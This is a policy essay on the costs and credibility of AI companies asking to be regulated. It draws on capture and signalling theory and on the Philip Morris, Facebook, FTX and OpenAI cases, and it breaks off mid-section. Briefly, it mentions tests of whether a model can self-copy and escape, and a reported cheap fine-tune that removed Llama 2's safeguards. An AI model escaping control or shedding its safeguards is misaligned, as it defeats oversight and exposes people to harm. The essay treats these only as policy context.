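# What it costs a frontier AI company to lead calls for its own regulation

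## Why an AI company might ask to be regulated, and what it risks

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Since 2023, such companies have repeatedly asked governments to regulate them. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that the United States require a government licence for the most powerful models, and in 2026 Anthropic called for binding rules on its own industry. Both companies faced heavy criticism for these requests. Developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) saw the proposals as a threat to their work. Rivals and politicians accused the companies of trying to shut out competition, and some AI safety advocates thought the proposals too weak or doubted that the companies meant them.

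Two bodies of theory help sort out these disputes. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how firms profit from rules that seem to restrain them, and most of the accusations draw on that work, whether or not the accuser knows it. Game theorists and political scientists have studied when an audience should believe a self-interested statement.

### Reasons to want a rule

The simplest reason a company might ask to be regulated is that the people who run it think the technology is dangerous. They could slow down or spend more on safety without a law, but competition makes this harder. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes the risk that firms racing for a market release unsafe models quickly and invest less in safety research. A company that holds back alone loses customers to those that don't, and the danger remains. A law that binds all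 of them removes most of that disadvantage, so a sincere company may want one even at some expense to itself.

A company may also have reasons to want regulation even if it doesn't believe AI is dangerous. If it sells across the United States, it may face different AI laws in dozens of states, and Congress could replace them with a single federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. A company can therefore campaign for federal regulation and end up with less regulation in total. Rules can also reassure cautious customers, such as hospitals and banks, that someone other than the seller has checked the product. A company that thinks a law is coming anyway will want a say in drafting it, because a badly drafted law could be expensive.

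*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and the researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts gave different explanations for why companies support regulation. A policy analyst thought that some companies sincerely put public health and safety first. The leader of a think tank accepted that some support was genuine but warned that more self-interested actors could co-opt it. Staff of a philanthropic foundation said that a large company may seek political advantage, for example by backing privacy rules when a competitor's privacy practices are unpopular. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already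 do, so that they spend nothing more while competitors have to catch up.

None of these people could see inside a company, so their answers list plausible motives but don't show how common each one is. Economists have studied the staffer's suggestion more than the others.

### How a rule can serve the firms it binds

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic statement of the argument that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works primarily for the industry's benefit. Its author, the University of Chicago economist Stigler, explained why an industry with influence over the state so often asks for rules instead of cash. Cash would attract newcomers who would share the subsidy, while rules can keep them out. Much of the evidence comes from licensing. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes, had not admitted a single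 new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms fell for decades while the freight they carried grew immensely, and around 1970 more than 5,000 hopeful truckers a year were still applying for certificates.

Writers now call this outcome regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase is not Stigler's. Stigler also described limits to the theory that people who cite it tend to leave out. One is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Official procedure also causes delays, and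 powerful outsiders get a hearing. A large firm that asks to be regulated may find that regulators listen to its smaller competitors.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a milder version of Stigler's theory from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can do real good and still favour large firms. One example is the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, since established companies can bear the expense far better than small innovators. Another is the American banking reforms of 2010, whose administrative costs drove many smaller banks out of the market. Peltzman's version suits AI better than Stigler's because it does not require anyone to show that the safety argument for a rule is false.

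Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave this mechanism its usual name in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm that cuts its prices to hurt competitors loses money for as long as the price war lasts. Raising competitors' costs is cheaper. It can pay even if the firm's own costs rise too, provided that, roughly, the market price rises by more than the firm's cost per unit does. The tactic works if competitors produce less or charge more, even if they stay in business. A costly legal requirement is one way to raise their costs, with the added advantage that the state enforces it.

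In the same year the economist Bruce Yandle explained why such rules often come with a moral argument. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. A politician could accept the bootleggers' help and use the Baptists' moral argument to justify the ban. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies this theory to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Frontier companies would then be the natural candidates for the bootleggers, but the analogy fits them imperfectly because one company can employ both researchers who fear the technology and executives who like what the rule would do to competitors.

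### The arithmetic of compliance

A rule's effects depend heavily on its design. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to document its models, pay outside testers and keep a compliance staff, and suppose this costs $10 million a year regardless of the firm's size. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 50 percent for one with revenue of $20 million, which would probably put the smaller firm out of business. The large firm could support such a law purely to get rid of the small one.

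Now let the law cover only firms with revenue above $500 million.

| Annual revenue (invented) | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The small firm now has a slight advantage over the large one. No firm pays more than 2 percent of its revenue, which is what $10 million comes to for a firm at the threshold. The mid-sized firm pays the largest share of its revenue, about seventeen times the giant's share, so a large company could still gain something on its nearest challengers by asking for this version of the law, though far less than before.

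Many AI proposals set their thresholds by the properties of a model, such as the computing power used to train it, and these thresholds do not cap the burden in the same way. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the frontier moves fast, so a fixed threshold that covers only the leaders today will in time cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. Ball also describes burdens that developers cannot meet by spending more money. Developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them, and they cannot guarantee that safeguards stay in place, because anyone who has the parameters can remove the safeguards. If the law required both, a closed company could pay to comply, but an open-weight developer would have to stop publishing the parameters.

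It is unclear how far any of this applies at the frontier. Only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the interviewee played it down. A think-tank executive reasoned that building a regulatory moat was not yet a goal for AI developers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That argument no longer holds, because the leading companies now have large revenues. An economist argued that regulatory barriers to entry mean little when a single training run costs a billion dollars, and that objection has held up better. Compliance costs of $10 million would be only 1% of that sum. Vipra and Korinek likewise find that the fixed cost of training already pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, though they count strategic lobbying among the practices that could deter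 entrants. On this reasoning, a burdensome rule is more likely to hurt developers somewhat behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition and found most open-weight models.

### How companies influence policy in practice

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The definition covers weak rules as well as heavy ones. Most of the people they interviewed, who follow American AI policy, worried more about weak rules, or none, than about too much regulation. Most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on AI.

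In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting among the most important channels of influence. This means steering what officials discuss and which solutions they come to regard as normal. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the management of information (mostly by withholding it) in 9. The status that officials grant to technical experts and executives came up in 7, as did the media, and donations and gifts came up in 4. The counts reflect what well-placed observers had in mind in early 2024, but they don't measure how much influence each channel carries, because there were few interviews and the researchers chose interviewees partly for convenience. Wei and colleagues also note, citing press reports, that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which bears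 directly on how seriously to take a public call for rules.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society contained more research and legal sources. So companies do not seem to be overwhelming officials with technical material in public comments. The method cannot show whether they do so in private meetings.

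Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture by powerful incumbents, who exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage. Metcalf adds that the resulting rules would cause harms and injustices of their own. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Metcalf to explain why AI regulation is vulnerable: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to the general law of contract, tort and crime.

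Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety work itself to steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. In their account of safety testing, a company publishes a policy under which certain test results will trigger certain precautions. It presents the tests as rigorous, which makes the policy look sufficient, and describes the science of testing as young, which makes binding law look premature. Government institutes and academics then help develop the science, sometimes with the companies' money, and their involvement lends authority to the voluntary scheme. Yew and Judge are concerned with the effect on lawmaking, which a company could produce without intending to. They do not claim that the tests are useless or that their stated purpose is a pretence.

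A frontier company can therefore be accused of regulatory capture whatever it asks for. A licence looks like a way to keep out newcomers, and a light disclosure rule looks like a way to avoid a heavier one. Sometimes the accusation will be right, but judging it requires knowing who would bear the rule's burden and what the likely alternative was. The accusers have interests too. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, uses its title phrase for an industry that alleges capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

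### When a call for regulation is believable

Talk is cheap, in the game theorist's sense, when it costs the speaker nothing. If sincere and insincere companies both profit from the same words, the words carry no information about which is which. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would find it too expensive. Let B be what a company gains when officials and the public believe it to be sincere. An act separates the sincere company from the insincere one when

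C(sincere) < B < C(insincere),

where C is the cost of the act to each. The sincere company comes out ahead by acting, and the insincere one would lose by copying it. If both costs lie below B, both companies act and the audience learns nothing.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reputation for sincerity is worth $50 million to each of two companies, one that already tests its models carefully and one that does not. A speech in favour of regulation costs either company $1 million in executives' time, so both give it. Opening every model to an outside tester with the power to delay its release costs the careful company $30 million and the other $80 million, so only the careful company will agree to it.

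A signal can distinguish companies that want a law from those that want only the reputation, even if it costs both the same. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains that actors who care more about an issue will pay for an expensive signal, while those who care less will not. A company that wants only the reputational benefit B will accept costs up to B. One that truly wants the law also puts some value V on what the act helps to achieve, so it will accept costs up to B + V.

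*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this reasoning to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to make good on them. It describes four mechanisms. An actor can tie its hands with a public commitment, for instance to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities. It can take on "installment costs" that it must meet later, such as continuing verification. Or it can accept "reducible costs", which it pays up front and may recover over time, depending on what it does. The paper's examples of these include investment in more interpretable models.

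In a case study on the release of large language models, the report treats OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and safety testing, as a signal that failed to convey a commitment to safety. It contrasts this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor released a comparable product, which gave up an early lead. Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time but wrote it as a director at CSET.

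By this standard, a bare call for regulation is a weak signal. It costs almost nothing when it is made, with serious expense only if the law passes, and it doesn't commit the company unless somebody holds it to its words when a bill appears. If compliance would cost $100 million and the bill has a 5 percent chance of passing (again, invented figures), the expected cost of supporting it is $5 million, and the company can reduce even that by quietly lobbying against the strict clauses. The signal is weaker still when the law would hurt competitors more, because an insincere company may expect to profit from it. Its cost of asking then falls below zero, and the condition for separation cannot hold. The cigarette maker Philip Morris was suspected of this motive when it backed federal regulation of tobacco.

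Support for a specific bill is better evidence of a company's sincerity, especially if the bill binds the company itself, spares its smaller competitors and has a real chance of passing. So is continued support after the penalties have begun. CSET notes that signals can be costly by accident, so an attack the company did not foresee reveals something about its sincerity only if the company keeps its position once it knows the consequences. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so an official can easily misjudge how much a gesture hurt the company.

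### Five kinds of cost

After calling for regulation, companies have faced five kinds of costs, which differ in who imposes them and how easily they can be traced to the call.

Hostility from open-source developers is the most visible risk, since people post it online. Programmers who build on open-weight models may avoid a company's products, refuse to work there or campaign against the bills it supports. The financial cost is hard to estimate because most of them leave no record of what they would otherwise have bought or built.

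A company loses credibility when its audience stops believing what it says about risk or policy. Some people conclude that its warnings are marketing, while others catch it lobbying against the kind of rules it had asked for. In the signalling model, the audience now gives less weight to the company's actions as well as its words, and B shrinks for everything the company does next.

Political retaliation means that officials use state power against the company, for example by cancelling contracts or restricting its business. Hostile words often come first. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). That October, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025,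 *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Such remarks attack the company's credibility. They become retaliation when an official act follows, and even then the officials may have had other quarrels with the company.

A company is at a competitive disadvantage when it carries a burden that its rivals don't, for example when it releases a product more slowly or a customer prefers a supplier with fewer restrictions. This is the only item on the list that can turn into a gain, as calculations of compliance costs show. It is also easy to blame on the wrong cause, because a company may lose business over a safety policy that it would have followed without asking for a law.

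A company that tells legislators its products could cause a catastrophe puts its knowledge of the danger on record, and a plaintiff can quote the statement in court. If the company sells shares to the public, it must also describe the risks to its business in a prospectus, which it files with the US securities regulator, and investors may pay less for the shares after reading it. Most of this legal and financial risk comes from the warning rather than the request for regulation, and a company could ask for the same law while admitting much less.

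## Earlier cases: Philip Morris, Facebook and FTX

Philip Morris, Facebook and the crypto exchange FTX each asked the US government for regulation before the AI companies did, and enough time has passed to see the results. Philip Morris is the best documented of the three because lawsuits forced it to release its internal papers.

### Philip Morris

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris soon began publicly calling on Congress to pass a law regulating tobacco.

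*Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) traced this change through about 3,000 company documents, most of them from 2000 and 2001. Philip Morris mainly expected to gain a better image. In the late 1990s nearly half of Americans viewed the company unfavourably, which hurt its share price, political influence and staff morale. In a poll it commissioned in March 2001, the share of adults with an unfavourable view fell from 50 to 35 percent once they knew that the company supported FDA regulation. That month Steve Parrish, its head of corporate affairs, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan to be seen as a normal, legitimate corporation.

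Executives also thought some regulation was coming whatever they did, and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. Supporting regulation could also help in court. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris pointed to that support as proof that it had changed.

Philip Morris tested which explanation for its new support for regulation people would believe. Members of 12 focus groups found business reasons, such as predictable rules and fewer lawsuits, more plausible than moral ones, so the company's public statements stressed stability and predictability. The groups were judging a cigarette maker, and people may be more willing to believe that an AI company has moral motives. Still, an AI company that says it wants rules because its product is dangerous has chosen the kind of explanation that people are less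 likely to believe.

Executives worried most about losing control of the bill. McDaniel and Malone found repeated fears of the issue "spinning out of control" on the floor of the House or Senate, where opponents could add amendments. Philip Morris also refused to negotiate on some terms. A 1965 law stopped states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had read it as also blocking certain lawsuits against the industry. When a senator's staff drafted a clause repealing that protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill containing it.

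Philip Morris also hid how closely it was involved. In June 2001 Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill and did not back it, but the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points and a draft op-ed for the bill's sponsor. One of the company's lawyers told a congressman that it was good that its competitors opposed the effort, because then nobody could call the effort pro-tobacco.

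The bills of 2001 failed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a stricter one that several leading health groups also supported. McDaniel and Malone suspected that it did so knowing the bill would fail, but the company kept supporting the legislation until it passed in June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. By then it had given up much of what it had asked for. This is clear from comparing its earlier demands with the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, written for legislators shortly before the final votes, and *Compromise or Capitulation*, a critique of the legislation by Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009).

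| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required large graphic warnings on front and back |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Banned them |
| Ingredients | No changes that spoil the taste or eliminate nicotine | Let the FDA order reductions, but not cut nicotine to zero |
| Claims of reduced risk | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged them by the effect on the whole population |
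| State law | Keep the 1965 preemption clause | Freed states to regulate much marketing, but barred state product standards |

The other large manufacturers opposed the Act, and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after Philip Morris's main brand. Philip Morris already sold about half of all American cigarettes. Reynolds American, the maker of Camel, told the trade outlet CSP Daily News that in a shrinking market a manufacturer can grow only by taking sales from another, and that limits on marketing make it harder to persuade smokers to switch brands. Lorillard, a smaller rival, complained that the bill would create a monopoly by "locking in the huge market share of our largest competitor". The Act also required FDA approval for many new products while exempting those on sale by February 2007.

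A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supported the bill, conceded to Investor's Business Daily that it could strengthen Philip Morris's position. Glantz and colleagues went further and argued that even a perfect public health law would have helped the company, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris was the market leader. If they were right, the Act helped Philip Morris by raising its rivals' costs.

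The sales figures fit that prediction only loosely. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, reported in its *2010 Annual Report* that Philip Morris's share of American cigarette sales slipped from 50.9 percent in 2008 to 49.8 percent in 2010, while Marlboro's share rose from 41.9 to 42.6 percent. Although shipments fell by 17 percent, operating income from cigarettes grew from $4.87 billion to $5.45 billion, mainly because the company raised its prices. A large increase in the federal cigarette tax took effect two months before Congress passed the Act, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The direct cost of the Act is easier to see. Philip Morris paid roughly $134 million in fees to fund the FDA's work in 2010, about 2.5 percent of its operating income from cigarettes.

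Marlboro's share was 39.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Altria Reports Modest Q2 Growth, Raises Low End of EPS* (2026). It has fallen only about three points in 16 years, so the brand's position looks fairly secure. It is unclear how much the Act contributed, because smokers are loyal to their brands anyway and nobody can observe what Marlboro's share would have been without it.

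The improvement in reputation was small. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Altria rose to 48th of 60 companies in a 2004 ranking, having never placed above 52nd. It also reported that state attorneys general credited Philip Morris with keeping to the marketing limits it had accepted in 1998. That compliance may explain the rise better than the company's lobbying in Washington does. The tobacco industry as a whole was still at the bottom of Harris Interactive's 2009 study of industry reputations, with no change from the year before, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Public Thinks Less of Pharmaceutical Industry in 2009* (2010). A separate Harris poll that year recorded a gain for tobacco companies, but the best explanation MarketingProfs could offer was that they had been out of the news.

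Officials didn't give the company much credit either. When President Obama signed the Act, he presented it as a victory over the tobacco companies, and an Altria spokesman had to remind The Washington Times (2009) that "we supported this". The argument in court also failed. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that Philip Morris and other companies had violated racketeering law, and an appeals court upheld the ruling weeks before the Act passed.

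Philip Morris lost little from its campaign and kept its market, but it gained far less goodwill than it had expected from its poll. An AI company differs in that its market is growing and its products change every few months, so a rule that makes it harder for customers to switch would protect a leading AI model for much less time than such a rule protected Marlboro.

### Facebook

On 30 March 2019, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an op-ed in the Washington Post, *The internet needs new rules. Let's start in these four areas*. The areas were harmful content, election integrity, privacy, and data portability (users' ability to move their personal data between services). Zuckerberg wanted more countries to adopt privacy rules like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Facebook already had to follow that law in Europe, so adopting similar rules elsewhere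 would have cost it less than a firm that had not yet complied with them.

Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, remarked that a Facebook campaign to be regulated would have seemed absurd a year earlier. Since then, the public had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Zuckerberg's op-ed also came days after a gunman in New Zealand livestreamed a massacre on the site. Most readers therefore took it as a response to pressure. David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on antitrust, asked whether anybody wanted the advice of a company under criminal and civil investigation. On the libertarian side, Gillespie (2019), in *I Believe We Need a More Active Role for Governments and Regulators*, wrote in Reason magazine that Zuckerberg had announced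 the end of the open internet era.

Facebook followed the op-ed with an advertising campaign. By early 2021 the company was telling Americans, especially readers of political newsletters, that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet rules in 1996 and that Facebook supported new ones. In March 2021 Zuckerberg proposed to Congress a specific change to Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Large platforms would keep that protection only if they could show that they had systems for finding and removing unlawful content.

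Facebook already had such systems, and tens of thousands of people working on safety and security. This fits a pattern that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does. Zuckerberg said that smaller platforms should face lighter requirements, which would have reduced Facebook's advantage, but critics doubted that a threshold would hold. Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped write Section 230, argued that weakening it would cement Facebook's dominance and make it harder for start-ups to compete. After Zuckerberg brought a paper on content rules to Brussels in February 2020, Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, said that Facebook should adapt to Europe's rules and not the reverse.

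By the end of 2024, Congress had passed neither a general privacy law nor a reform of Section 230 along these lines, so the campaign achieved little in Washington. It also didn't restore trust. Shortly before the op-ed, Facebook had fallen 43 places to 94th of 100 in the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations. Five years later the company, by then called Meta, was still among the lowest-ranked, according to Parsers VC's *Corporate Reputation in America*. In between, a former employee, Frances Haugen, had given the press and Congress internal research on harm to teenagers and other subjects, which alone could have cancelled out any goodwill from the advertisements.

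Facebook's troubles shouldn't be attributed to its call for regulation. The Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion in July 2019, but for privacy violations that came before the op-ed. Its advertising revenue roughly doubled between 2018 and 2021, so advertisers and users don't seem to have punished it much for anything. Facebook did lose credibility, but it had lost most of it before Zuckerberg wrote the op-ed. AI companies asked for regulation earlier in their industry's life. When OpenAI proposed licensing in 2023, it had not had a scandal on the scale of Cambridge Analytica, so its audience had less reason to assume that it was trying to escape something worse.

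### FTX

FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2022 its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the industry's best-known supporter of the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced that August. The bill would have let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American derivatives markets, regulate direct trading in bitcoin and similar assets. Platforms would have had to register with the CFTC, keep customers' assets separate from their own and guard against conflicts of interest.

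The strongest objections came from developers of decentralised finance (DeFi), programs that run on a blockchain and let people trade or lend without a company in the middle. In October 2022 a crypto lawyer, Gabriel Shapiro, published a leaked draft of the bill, and developers feared that its definition of a trading platform was broad enough to cover their software. An exchange like FTX could pay for a compliance department and register, but a program that nobody controls can't, so the bill might have effectively banned FTX's decentralised competitors. Developers of open-weight AI models later objected to licensing on similar grounds.

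Bankman-Fried made things worse that same week with a post titled *Possible Digital Asset Industry Standards*. He wrote that people should remain free to write and publish code, but might need a licence to run websites that give ordinary American investors access to DeFi, or to market it to them. Most people reach DeFi through such websites, so many developers saw little difference between this and licensing DeFi itself. Erik Voorhees, the founder of the crypto exchange ShapeShift, published a long rebuttal and debated Bankman-Fried on a podcast. Bankman-Fried, who had called the post a draft, thanked his critics, revised parts of it, and said that the bill should protect customers of centralised exchanges without endangering DeFi. He still supported the bill.

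Bankman-Fried had little time to find out whether the concessions would work. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that it would sell its holdings of FTX's own token. Zhao called this risk management after recent revelations, but added that Binance would not support people who lobby against others in the industry behind their backs. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because it had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm use billions of dollars of their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

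Zhao's remark is the only evidence that lobbying for regulation contributed to the collapse, and it is weak. FTX collapsed because deposits were missing. Resentment over the lobbying may have given a competitor one more reason to act when it did, but a solvent exchange would probably have survived the sale.

On 1 December 2022 the Senate Agriculture Committee held a hearing on FTX's collapse, at which the CFTC's chairman again asked for the new powers. The committee never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. FTX's failure strengthened the argument for separating customers' assets, but it also made the bill embarrassing to support. The bill might have failed anyway, because it was already short of time and DeFi developers objected to it. In May 2024 the House returned to the same idea and passed a different bill that would have given the CFTC authority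 over much of the crypto market, but the Senate did not take it up.

Days after FTX's bankruptcy, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried in messages whether his praise for regulation had been just public relations. He agreed that it had, and said that regulators make everything worse. Before November 2022, his conduct would have passed several tests of sincerity. He supported a specific bill that bound his own company and had some chance of passing, and he was one of the largest political donors in the country. But prosecutors later charged that more than $100 million of his political spending had come from customers' deposits, and such spending is a sign of sincerity only if donors use their own money.

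Bankman-Fried also stood to gain American customers from the bill. FTX did most of its business offshore and kept Americans off its main exchange, so a clear federal registration could have opened a large market to it. AI companies do not need a bill for this, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling to Americans without a licence when they asked for rules.

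## OpenAI's licensing proposal of 2023 and the open-source reaction

ChatGPT was less than six months old when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the hearing historic because he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Facebook had already asked to be regulated, but Altman went further by asking for a government agency with the power to stop his company from releasing its main product.

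### What Altman proposed

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, contains the fullest version of the plan, in Altman's reply to Senator John Kennedy, who wanted two or three specific rules. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Second, he proposed safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, for example to check whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Third, he wanted independent experts to carry out audits, as well as the company and the agency. Earlier in the hearing, he had agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

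Altman also told senators that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, not on start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects. He proposed the licensing agency for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and did not think the models of the time needed one.

Altman repeated this in writing a month later. In *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. He conceded that nobody had settled how to define such models or how to avoid overburdening smaller firms.

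Altman listed air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents. Airlines were also one of Stigler's main examples of licensing that kept out newcomers, but those licences were economic. Officials could refuse an airline because they thought a route already had enough airlines. Altman was describing a safety licence, which in principle goes to everyone who passes the test. The difference matters less if only a few firms can afford the test or if officials have wide discretion over what counts as passing.

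On 22 May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the idea internationally in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than artificial general intelligence, would probably need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. This body might track computing power and energy use to find projects to inspect. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would be exempt from such regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

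### Where the threshold would fall

Much of the later argument turned on that threshold, and Altman described it in several ways within about five weeks.

| Threshold Altman or OpenAI suggested | Models it would have covered in mid-2023 |
|---|---|
| A set amount of computing power used in training | Depends on the number, which he did not give |
| Ability to persuade or manipulate people | Arguably GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, and some weaker ones |
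| Ability to help create new biological agents | Probably none |
| More capable than models already shown to be safe | Only successors to GPT-4 |
| Superintelligence | None |

The first three come from his answer to Senator Jon Ossoff, who had pressed him for a definition. Altman preferred capabilities to computing power because they track danger more closely, but he admitted that they are harder to define. Persuasion was an odd choice because he wanted to leave existing models alone, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, cited new research at the same hearing in which chatbots had changed users' opinions.

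Readers in 2023 could see the plan as a threat to half the industry or as a promise to regulate nothing for years. Some thought it would delay regulation. The blog Jabberwocking put superintelligence the better part of 20 years away and called the proposal pie in the sky. Tech.co's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony* quoted Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert, who thought Altman wanted a new agency because waiting for one "buys him lots of time to pretend they're unregulated". Open-source developers mostly saw the plan as a threat.

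### Why a licence is hard on open-weight models

Altman's plan relied on powers that work well when a company runs its model on its own computers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but badly when anyone can download it.

If an agency withdrew OpenAI's licence, the company could switch off its model the same day. Once an open-weight model has been copied to thousands of private machines, nobody can switch it off, so an agency would have to be nearly certain that it was safe before allowing its release. The agency would therefore have reason to demand stronger proof from an open developer than from a closed one, even if their models were identical.

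A licence might also require the developer to police its users. Ball observed that open-weight developers often cannot do this. Altman told Senator Amy Klobuchar that OpenAI can detect a person who generates misleading election posts in bulk, even when a single post would be acceptable.

Further training can remove an open model's safeguards cheaply. In October 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. An agency that tested only the published version of a model would therefore learn little about the risk. It would have to test the most dangerous version someone could make from it. Programmers also constantly modify and republish open models, and Altman did not explain whether each modified version would need a licence.

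The exemption was a real answer to these worries for the models that existed in 2023. All the open-weight models of that spring were well behind GPT-4, so any threshold above GPT-4 would have left them alone. How long that would have lasted is another matter. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model of July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

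6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1. The model does exceed 10²⁵, the European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Llama 3.1 was roughly as capable as GPT-4, so a capability threshold fixed at the 2023 frontier would have covered open-weight models in a little over a year. Altman also told Ossoff that a computing threshold might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient, which would extend it to more open-weight models.

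### The open-source case against the threshold

A well-placed threshold could satisfy a start-up with a small model, but not people who wanted the most powerful models to be open, because the licence was meant for those models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches programmers to build AI systems, made their case at length in July 2023.

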